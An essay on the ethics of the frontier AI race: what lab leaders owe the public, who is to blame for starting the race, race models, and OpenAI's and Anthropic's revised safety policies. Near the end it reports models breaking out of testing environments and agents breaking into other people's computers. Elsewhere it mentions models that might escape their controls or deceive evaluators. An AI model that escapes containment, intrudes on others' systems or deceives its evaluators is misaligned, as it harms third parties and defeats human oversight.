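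Amodei agrees that society must have a say. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants regulators to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Labs would then have more legitimate authority than they have now, because someone outside the company could refuse permission.

An American lab might say that elected officials already know about the danger and have let it continue. That is weak authority for racing, since officials can fail to forbid something without approving it, and about 96% of the people at risk live outside the United States. American politicians also disagree. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

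Supporters of speed can point out that people with fatal diseases haven't agreed to wait for a cure. But a lab that holds back fails to rescue these people rather than endangering them, and most of us think endangering a stranger requires a stronger reason than leaving one without help. Many consequentialists would reject that distinction.

### Dirty hands

Even if a lab is right to race, all things considered, it might still wrong the people it puts at risk. The political theorist Michael Walzer defended the idea that a right choice can also wrong someone in "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973).

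Walzer imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, the bombs will explode within a day, and soldiers have captured a rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but he orders it to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thinks he may have done the best thing available and is still guilty, because a moral rule still applies when someone has a good reason to override it.

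On Walzer's view, a good politician knows he is guilty and doesn't pretend otherwise. But Walzer doesn't think feeling guilty is enough. He is drawn to *The Just Assassins*, a play by Albert Camus in which a revolutionary kills a Russian grand duke and accepts execution as his punishment. Walzer's worry is that there is usually nobody to punish leaders who break moral rules for reasons of state.

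Bernard Williams explained in "Ethical Consistency" (1965) how an overridden duty can survive. If two of my beliefs contradict each other, I give one up because it must be false. But if two of my duties conflict, the one I don't act on may still have been real. Suppose I promised to meet a friend but stopped to help at a road accident. I did the right thing, but I still owe her an explanation, which philosophers call a moral remainder.

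In "Politics and Moral Character" (1978), Williams argued that only politicians who are reluctant to do terrible things when they are necessary are likely to avoid doing them when they aren't. The same is probably true of people who run labs. A leader who feels that racing wrongs nobody will be slow to notice when it stops being necessary.

Utilitarians object that if an act was right on balance, there is nothing to answer for. A surgeon who amputates a gangrenous leg to save a patient doesn't owe the patient an apology. The philosopher R. M. Hare accepted that feeling guilty about breaking a good rule can be useful, because it makes people break the rule less often, but he didn't think the feeling showed that they had done wrong.

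The surgeon's patient, however, agreed to the operation and benefits from it. In a 1978 example from Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Most people think he is right to do so and should pay the owner afterwards. A utilitarian can agree that he should pay, perhaps because having to pay discourages people from burning furniture needlessly. So the two sides can agree about what he owes even if they disagree about whether he wronged the owner.

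In the hiker's case, the cabin's owner loses his furniture, but a lab that lowers the overall risk may leave nobody with worse prospects. Such a lab seems more like a firefighter than Walzer's politician. But outsiders can't easily tell whether it does lower the risk, and if it has misjudged C or x, it has made everyone less safe without asking them. It therefore owes them at least a chance to check its judgement.

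### What would a lab leader still owe?

A leader who races as a lesser evil owes the public candour about the risk, because people can't object to a danger or protect themselves from it unless they know about it. Several leaders have been more candid than executives in most dangerous industries. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In January 2026 Amodei warned that we were "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

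Coxon thinks this candour is incomplete. According to Rediff's *Former Anthropic Researcher Alleges AI Firms Are 'Gambling With Our Lives'* (2026), he alleges that executives play down the risks in public while many privately fear catastrophe. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. A fully candid leader would publish his estimates of R, C, s and x, with his reasons, so that others could dispute them.

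Outsiders also need access to check what a lab tells them. Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Outlook India reports that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk replied that "Dario is right" but didn't announce any policy. Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators, but he thinks the labs haven't delivered everything they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

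A moral remainder is what someone owes after acting justifiably. Feinberg's hiker wasn't careless, but he still has to pay. By the same reasoning, a lab that imposes a risk as a lesser evil should accept liability for the harm even if it was careful. Amodei opposes weakening existing liability law, and in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he says AI companies should be responsible for harms they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, but that standard doesn't cover harm caused by a careful lab.

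Nobody could collect compensation after human extinction, so a lab would have to compensate people for that risk in advance. Anthropic's public benefit fund and its founders' pledges to charity might count as part of this, but they will help only some of the people at risk. Bradley and Saad point out that if you steal from me, a generous gift to a stranger doesn't repair the wrong, and even if you pay me back, you have still wronged me.

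A leader who says he races from necessity should also be willing to give up profit when it conflicts with caution. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. It has now postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI reports that it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and will move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities work. Altman also gave up a fortune by taking no shares in OpenAI.

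Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, so his company will wait less than a quarter as long as he thinks every lab should. He has some excuse, because a lab that waits alone loses ground to its rivals and may gain the world little time. But the gap gives some idea of how much caution Anthropic is willing to exercise on its own.

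Finally, a leader should say what would make the lab stop. The lesser-evil argument holds only while x is below the limit. If rivals became nearly as careful as the lab, R − C would be close to zero and the lab would have little reason to race. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI cannot be built safely. But this condition depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and they have strong reasons not to change their minds. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why they would notice that they were wrong and stop.

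Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should leave the race on its own and turn to advocacy, or to safety research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would. According to Diario TI, Amodei describes the company's new voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Labs have previously changed their promises to pause.

A more convincing condition would name an event that people outside the lab could recognise. A lab could promise, for example, to stop training more capable models if its independent evaluators found they could no longer tell whether its latest model was deceiving them. It could also promise to stop competing if the evaluators judged the leading rival to be at least as careful.

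## Who is to blame for starting or intensifying a race?

People started the AI race, and several of them wrote down their reasons at the time, though a lab that races to keep AI out of worse hands treats the race as something it found already under way. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of their messages, which came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The two sides chose much of what came out, so the record is incomplete and may be slanted. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's claims in May because he had sued too late, and never ruled on their merits.

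### From one lab to several

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. According to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, he hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by getting the best developers onto one team. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) recounts that he sold the company to Google in January 2014, turning down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg. Elon Musk had tried to prevent the sale because he didn't want Larry Page, Google's co-founder, to control the future of AI. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) adds that Page then agreed to a safety council that included Musk, but it met only once and Musk dismissed it as worthless.

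In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI, then a non-profit, that December. The same day, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI, and suggested paying each employee $100,000 to $200,000 a year more. Two months later Musk wrote that OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" unless it hired the best people in the world. Hassabis also had a grievance. In Mallaby's telling, Musk and Reid Hoffman, another early backer of OpenAI, double-crossed him by using what they had heard about DeepMind's plans at the safety council's meeting.

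OpenAI's founders had hoped to enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely. By July 2017, Ilya Sutskever, its leading scientist, was writing that OpenAI needed the best AI results every year and an overwhelming hardware advantage. In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, which its lawyer later called critical to staying competitive with DeepMind, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* (2026).

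In July 2017 Musk sent two colleagues an article about Beijing's AI plans and warned that China would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. Greg Brockman, another founder, answered that OpenAI should become a for-profit company and eventually a government project. If Musk was right about China, though, faster progress at OpenAI would also have sped up China's AI development.

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, expecting to concentrate on research at first. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Atlantic reported a year later that OpenAI's leaders had hurried it out after hearing rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic. If so, Anthropic's model sped up the race even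 though the company hadn't released it.

OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, and its staff were surprised by how popular it became. Hassabis responded, "This is war", according to Fortune (2026). Google declared an internal "code red", announced its own chatbot in February 2023 and merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab in April. Anthropic released Claude in March. Hassabis has since said that every major lab had an equivalent system when ChatGPT came out, and that he had wanted to keep AI in the lab for longer. Three years after ChatGPT's release, Google's Gemini model in turn prompted a "code red" at OpenAI, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026).

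Musk signed the call for a six-month pause in March 2023 and incorporated xAI in the same month. When he sued OpenAI a year later, the company's lawyers argued in a filing that he wanted xAI to catch up by exploiting OpenAI's work (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

### How extra racers add to the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), two years before OpenAI existed. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

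A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at:

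`s = µ/(e × n)`

If this is 1 or more, the teams take full precautions. When µ and *e* are both 1, a lone team is completely safe, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster, and ten teams run a 90% risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the risk of disaster when *e* is 1, calculated from their formulas.

| | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 | 2 teams, µ = 10 | 5 teams, µ = 10 |
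|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Teams know nothing** | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| **Each knows its own capability** | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| **Everyone knows everything** | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut corners to stay ahead. When µ and *e* are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everything than to know only their own capability. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% if they know everything and 78% if each knows only its own capability. More teams usually raise the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

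These percentages aren't forecasts. The model describes a single race between teams that all dislike each other equally, and it leaves out what a winner does with an AI that works. Two of OpenAI's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, worried about this in 2017, when they wrote that they feared an "AGI dictatorship" under either Hassabis or Musk. If a monopoly is dangerous enough, a second team may be worth some extra risk of an accident. The model does show that a new team can make everyone less safe without being more reckless than the others, because the others respond to it.

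### Does a rival's free choice break the chain?

OpenAI could say that it never made Google do anything. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended a similar principle in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken, and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on the flames as they are dying out. They say the stranger caused the forest fire, because his free and deliberate act breaks the causal chain from the cigarette.

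The law sometimes holds a person liable for harm that someone else freely chose to cause. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator went out for wallpaper and left a client's front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole her jewellery. The court held the decorator liable because the point of locking a door is to keep thieves out. Foreseeing someone else's choice therefore matters most when a person has a duty to guard against that choice.

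OpenAI had taken on something like this duty. In its 2018 charter, it expressed concern about a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. Its leaders also knew from experience how DeepMind responded to a challenge. They could foresee the kind of reaction ChatGPT would provoke from rivals, though they don't seem to have foreseen how strong it would be.

Foreseeing that competitors will hurry isn't enough to make OpenAI blameworthy. A company that releases a good cancer drug foresees the same thing, and nobody blames it. OpenAI did wrong only if the response it could expect endangered other people and it lacked a good enough reason to go ahead. It had a serious reason to release ChatGPT, because people can get used to AI and discover its faults while the systems are still weak. The release also made the public and politicians take notice, and the pause letter and the statement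 on extinction both came out within six months. But Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner argued in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) that the release appeared to spur frantic corner-cutting, and they praised Anthropic for having waited. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time.

A company can less easily call a rival's response an independent choice if it wanted that response. When Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

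None of this reduces Google's responsibility for what it did, because blame isn't a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves. If two drivers race through a town and one of them kills a pedestrian, each can be fully to blame.

### The second entrant and the tenth

In the simplest version of the model, with µ and *e* both at 1, the second team to enter raises the risk from 0 to 50%, and the tenth raises it from 89% to 90%. This suggests that the second entrant is about 45 times as responsible as the tenth.

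But once ten teams are racing, the risk would fall by the same 1.1 percentage points if any one of them dropped out. In the model, the second team to join and the tenth therefore have equal reason to leave. If the disaster is human extinction, even the tenth team's departure would prevent about 89 million expected deaths.

Blame also depends on what people knew when they entered. A late entrant generally affects the race less than an early one, but has less excuse. In 2015 Altman and Musk saw only one serious rival, Google, and could hope to balance it. By 2023 Musk had seen that OpenAI, which he helped create, had not restrained Google, and he had signed a letter warning of an out-of-control race.

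Having nobody to race doesn't automatically make the first lab innocent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI in 2015. By joining a company in that position, DeepMind gave outsiders a reason to fear a monopoly. Hassabis would have done more to prevent a race if he had found a way to share control of the single team he wanted.

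### Rhetoric, hiring and warnings

People can intensify a race through talk alone. If two teams know nothing about their capabilities and µ is 1, both take full precautions when *e* is 0.5, but they run a 50% risk of catastrophe when *e* is 1. Anyone who persuades a lab's staff that a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe is pushing *e* towards 1. Musk did this in 2016 when he told Brockman that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2018, Brockman argued for the opposite attitude, writing that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, and that OpenAI should make clear it would not destroy the world in a close race.

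Hiring has a weaker effect, at least when a lab just hires a researcher from a competitor. But bidding wars raise pay, which draws more people into the field, and convince everyone involved that the labs are fighting each other. OpenAI made its first pay rises in response to a rumour about DeepMind.

Warnings about AI may also have helped to start the race. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that AI could kill everyone, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AI, partly because he was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Even if Altman is right, Yudkowsky is much less to blame than someone who wanted a race. OpenAI's founders treated his argument against building AI carelessly as a reason to build it. People who publish warnings should still consider how ambitious readers will respond, especially if they say that whoever builds AI first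 will control the future.

### Szilard's mistaken race

In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of success within two or three years was probably above 10%, and added that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. This may be good advice for a car company, but overestimating a competitor in AI is risky if it starts a race that could kill everyone.

The physicist Leo Szilard helped start the race to build an atomic bomb. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. Szilard feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, urging him to support work that could lead to one. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* points out that Germany decided against a full-scale project in June 1942. German experts thought a bomb would take three or four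 years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also couldn't rule out that a bomb would set the atmosphere on fire.

Szilard's belief was reasonable in 1939. German scientists had discovered fission, Germany was about to invade Poland, and Szilard had no easy way to learn what Hitler was planning. That excuses him for sending the letter, and may justify it, since even a small chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb was terrible. But people who build something dangerous because of a rival are excused only if they keep checking that the rival is still building it. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany had no bomb, yet hardly anyone besides the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project because of it.

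Belfield gives a second example. In the late 1950s American analysts, including Daniel Ellsberg, expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In 1961 they learned that it had four, when the United States had about forty. Belfield acknowledges that mistakes also happen in the other direction. American officials thought the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets built one in four years. These cases show that clever, well-meaning people with secret information can be badly wrong, but not that fears of a race are usually wrong.

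Belfield recommends finding out whether there really is a race. This is consistent with the finding that information makes races more dangerous, because that finding comes from a model in which everyone is already racing and the information is about how close their rivals are. Szilard didn't know whether he had a rival at all. In the simplest version of the model, learning that he had none would have removed the risk entirely.

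OpenAI's founders could check on their rival more easily than Szilard could check on his. They were right that Google was trying to build general AI, though they expected it to succeed sooner than it has. They could also talk to Google. If Musk was right that the safety council was a sham, he had at least tried talking. But if Hassabis had held the meeting in good faith, Musk gave up very early on the easiest way to avoid a race. One meeting was not much evidence for either conclusion.

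A lab can also judge its rivals correctly but be wrong about the value of winning. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a post on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, Katja Grace compares the labs to cities rushing to drag in wooden horses before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

### Was it coming anyway?

In a 2015 email, Altman asked whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He was probably right that nobody could stop it forever, but a lab's founders affect when a technology arrives and how many groups are competing by then, and both can matter more than whether it eventually arrives.

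Belfield thinks Szilard and his colleagues may have brought the atomic bomb forward by about a decade, because the United States would have struggled to justify the cost in peacetime. Stalin might then have died before anyone had the bomb, which could have made international control easier. This is speculation, and another government might have started its own project. Still, if each lost year of preparation for powerful AI adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, as in earlier examples, developers who brought it forward by even two years would bear a heavy responsibility.

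The argument that a chatbot like ChatGPT was coming anyway is fairly strong, because if other labs had equivalent systems, one of them would probably have released one within a year or so. Founding OpenAI is harder to excuse this way, because it turned a field with one dominant company into a contest. Founding OpenAI may even have helped Google. In a 2018 message in the email archive, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that if OpenAI published its research without being able to compete seriously, Google could copy its advances.

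### Do starters owe more than others?

In a 1983 House of Lords case, a squatter named James Miller fell asleep with a lit cigarette. He woke to find his mattress smouldering, moved to another room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. The Lords upheld his conviction for arson. He had started the fire by accident, but once he noticed it he had a duty to do something, such as call the fire brigade.

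People who started the AI race for good reasons, or by mistake, may deserve no blame for starting it but still be to blame if they see it getting out of control and do nothing. They are like someone who starts a fire through no fault of their own. Any neighbour who sees the smoke should call the fire brigade, but the person who started the fire should go to more trouble and expense to stop it. Likewise, those who started the race should accept larger losses than later entrants to help end it, though this doesn't entitle later entrants to wait for them.

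A duty to end the race also depends on having some power to do so, and people who start races often lose control of them. In July 1945, Szilard and 69 other scientists signed a petition he had organised, asking that the United States use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender and Truman had personally made the decision. The petition had no visible effect. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, although he now has his own lab. According to Fortune (2026), some DeepMind employees wondered in August whether Hassabis's new role as chairman would end with him leaving Google. Founders who think the race has become too dangerous therefore have reason to act while people still have to listen to them.

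Developers who helped to spread a false alarm can also correct it, and people will find the correction more convincing coming from them. This takes some tact. In October 1961 Ellsberg influenced a speech in which an American official let the Soviets know that the United States had discovered there was no missile gap. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had withdrawn an ultimatum over Germany four days earlier, and the Soviets took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. Nine days after the speech, they tested the most powerful bomb in history.

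## Do rivals who cut corners lower or raise a developer's obligations?

Suppose a lab has finished training a model and set aside a month to test it for dangerous abilities. Then a rival releases a similar model after hardly any testing. The lab's managers might think that the rival's carelessness frees them from some of their duties, adds to those duties, or changes nothing. Philosophers have defended all three views, mostly for cases unrelated to technology.

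### Three answers

Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known argument that duties shrink when others ignore theirs. In *Leviathan* (1651), he held that people should always want to follow the rules that make peace possible, such as keeping promises, but have to act on them only when it is safe. Someone who kept them where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". But he also held that people must seek peace as long as they have any hope of getting it, and that a person who breaks the rules despite good assurance that others will keep them is choosing war.

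The legal philosopher Liam Murphy argues that fairness limits how much each person owes. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he treats helping people in need as a shared project of everyone who can help, and concludes that nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. If ending poverty would cost each well-off person 5% of their income when all of them paid, each owes at most 5%, even if most pay nothing.

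Anja Karnein disagrees in "Putting Fairness in Its Place" (2014). Suppose two adults pass a pond where two children are drowning, and each adult could easily save one child. If one adult walks away, it is unfair that the other has to go in twice. Karnein argues that the remaining adult has a complaint against the one who left, but not against the second child, who did nothing to cause the unfairness. She concludes that the remaining adult has a duty to take up the slack by doing the other's share too. Peter Singer had argued in 1972 that a duty to help doesn't get smaller because other people ignore it.

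Murphy and Karnein disagree about duties to help, but a duty not to endanger people doesn't shrink when others breach it. If half the drivers in a town are drunk, the others still may not have two drinks each before driving, and a sober driver can't complain that she is doing more than her share. Each pedestrian has a claim against each driver, and one driver's breach doesn't cancel what another owes. Murphy doesn't extend his limit on duties to help to duties of this kind.

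Other people's recklessness can still change what a duty requires in practice. A sober driver on a road full of drunk drivers should go more slowly than usual. But on a motorway where everybody is speeding, she might endanger more people by driving slowly than by going a little faster than she otherwise would.

### A month of testing

During the month of testing, the lab looks for faults in its own model so that it doesn't harm people, and the delay also gives the world a little more time to prepare. The labs have to share the burden of giving the world time, because one lab's wait achieves little if the others rush ahead. Murphy's argument therefore has some force against waiting just to slow the field down, but almost none against testing.

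Suppose an untested model has a 2% chance of leading to a disaster, and testing lowers this to 0.5%. If a lab and its rival both release untested models and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 3.96%. If the lab tests its model and the rival doesn't, the chance is 2.49%. The lab's testing lowers the chance by about 1.5 percentage points, almost as much as it would if the rival had also tested.

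But the risks may not be independent. A terrorist who wants a model's help making a weapon can use the rival's model instead, so the lab's safeguards against this will protect hardly anyone. The rival's release does nothing, however, to reduce the danger that the lab's own model will break out of its controls. So the managers need to know which dangers the tests are for before deciding whether to skip the month of testing.

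On Karnein's view, a lab may owe more once a rival cuts corners. The lab's staff know how such models fail, so they could help hospitals or banks defend themselves against the rival's model. Murphy would hold them only to their fair share of this work.

The managers might cite Hobbes and reply that a lab that keeps testing will become prey. But a lab delayed by a month usually loses customers but survives, and governments can restrain its rivals, which nobody could do in the lawless condition Hobbes describes. Skipping the tests would also endanger bystanders who have broken no rules. Hobbes might have accepted this, since he thought people without a government have a right to everything, but most of us think defending yourself against an attacker is different from putting a stranger at risk.

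The lab could still use the lesser-evil argument that a careless rival will win if the lab waits. In the earlier example, a rival's win carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, the careful lab's win carries a 10% risk, and the careful lab has a 30% chance of winning. If skipping the tests raises the careful lab's own risk to 11%, it lowers the overall risk only if it also raises the lab's chance of winning above 33%. One month will rarely raise it that much. Even if it did, the lab would still owe an explanation to the people it endangered.

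### How people respond to a careless rival

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave when a competitor takes risks. They analysed the choices of 338 volunteers, whom they had recruited online and matched in pairs. Each player took the part of a company in a technology race. In every round, a player who chose Safe moved one step forward and a player who chose Unsafe moved one and a half. Players also earned points in each round:

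| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. But each Unsafe choice raised the chance that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

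From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 58% of the time on average, with 64% in the group with the lowest risk and 56% in the other two. With a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe was a sensible choice, because two players who always chose it could expect about 61 points each, while two who always chose Safe could expect 59. With a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect only about 7 points each, yet players in that group still chose it more than half the time.

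The rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han separately measured how willing players were to gamble, and this did not predict their choices.

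Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead seemed slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

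Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses, and the data didn't support the hypotheses they had registered. They also warn that the results don't prove that one player's move caused the other's. The Future of Life Institute funded research by Han on this subject.

The experiment is a poor guide to whether firms would endanger the public to keep up with a rival, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Losers were also safe from setbacks, while an AI catastrophe would kill them too. And a company has lawyers and a safety team and faces regulators, any of which could make it more careful than a volunteer playing for a few pounds. Still, if rivals do tend to copy each other, a lab that skips its tests makes other labs more likely to skip theirs, and it should count that as part of the harm it does.

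### How labs wrote rivals into their rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down what they might do if a rival is less careful. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to put safeguards in place before it releases a model that could help to cause severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires.

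Before relaxing its safeguards because a rival had released a system with weaker ones, OpenAI would have to confirm the release rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to back this up. OpenAI reasons that the rival's release could already have raised the risk and made OpenAI's own safeguards less able to reduce it.

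OpenAI is therefore claiming only that its safeguards might prevent less harm than before, not that a rival's carelessness cancels its duty. This is reasonable when a criminal could use either company's model. It is much less convincing for a model that might act dangerously on its own, but the clause extends beyond misuse to models that can speed up AI research, including work on improving themselves.

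The clause soon drew criticism. Fortune's (2025) account of the objections names Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The Decoder noted that the framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

OpenAI says it would stay more protective than the careless developer to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". But under this rule, the minimum for OpenAI's safeguards depends on how weak the worst lab's are. Suppose three labs score 90, 80 and 30 on some scale of safeguards. If the first two both had this rule, they could drop to 31 and still be more protective than the third. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this. But each lab might decide that its own cut made no meaningful difference, as Glover's bandits did when they took one bean each, even if the cuts together were dangerous. OpenAI's leaders would also be judging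 whether their own company met the condition, though a board committee oversees them.

Anthropic changed its rules more radically in February 2026. It had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

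Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

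Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place. The announcement cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

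Being unable to meet a safeguard is a weak reason to drop a promise to pause, because a company that can't protect a model from thieves can still decide not to build it. The case for the change therefore depends on the claim that a pause would let careless rivals take the lead, and Anthropic admits that "this situation has not yet arisen". In Anthropic's defence, changing a promise openly in advance is more honest than breaking it when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic could also have kept the promise in name by defining the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but says it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

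Critics and defenders also disagree about what companies with such policies had promised. One commenter on the online post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that an early account of these policies had discussed escape clauses. Another replied that it would be odd to read a promise to delay as binding only if other developers delayed too. If people joined or trusted Anthropic because of that promise, it owes them at least a clear explanation of why it changed its mind, whatever its rivals do. A few months before the post, and before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith had written that companies' power to revise such policies shows the limits of relying on them, especially as competition intensifies.

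Anthropic's new policy still contains two commitments to delay, both for models that could greatly speed up research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. But Anthropic makes no commitment to delay if it is level with a careless rival, which is when people outside the labs most need protection.

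Anthropic partly filled this gap in April. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. That is better than saying nothing, but it doesn't commit the company to pausing. The procedure may matter more. If Anthropic relies heavily on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead, it has to publish what it knows about those rivals and what it has done to encourage regulation, and its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report.

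### Can a lab stop alone?

In the summer of 2026, after their models broke out of testing environments, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards. Anthropic later postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

People who say that no lab can stop alone may mean that the company would collapse, that it would lose its place in the race, or that stopping would do no good. The summer pauses are evidence that a lab can stop part of its work for a time without collapsing. Both companies probably kept their places in the race, since both released new flagship models in November. But the pauses were partial, and the companies announced them close together, so neither was entirely alone. We can infer little from them about what would happen to a lab that stopped for a year.

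Whether a pause by one lab does any good depends on its purpose. If a lab pauses because its agents have been breaking into other people's computers, it protects those people even if every rival carries on. But a lab that pauses to give the world more time needs its rivals to pause too.

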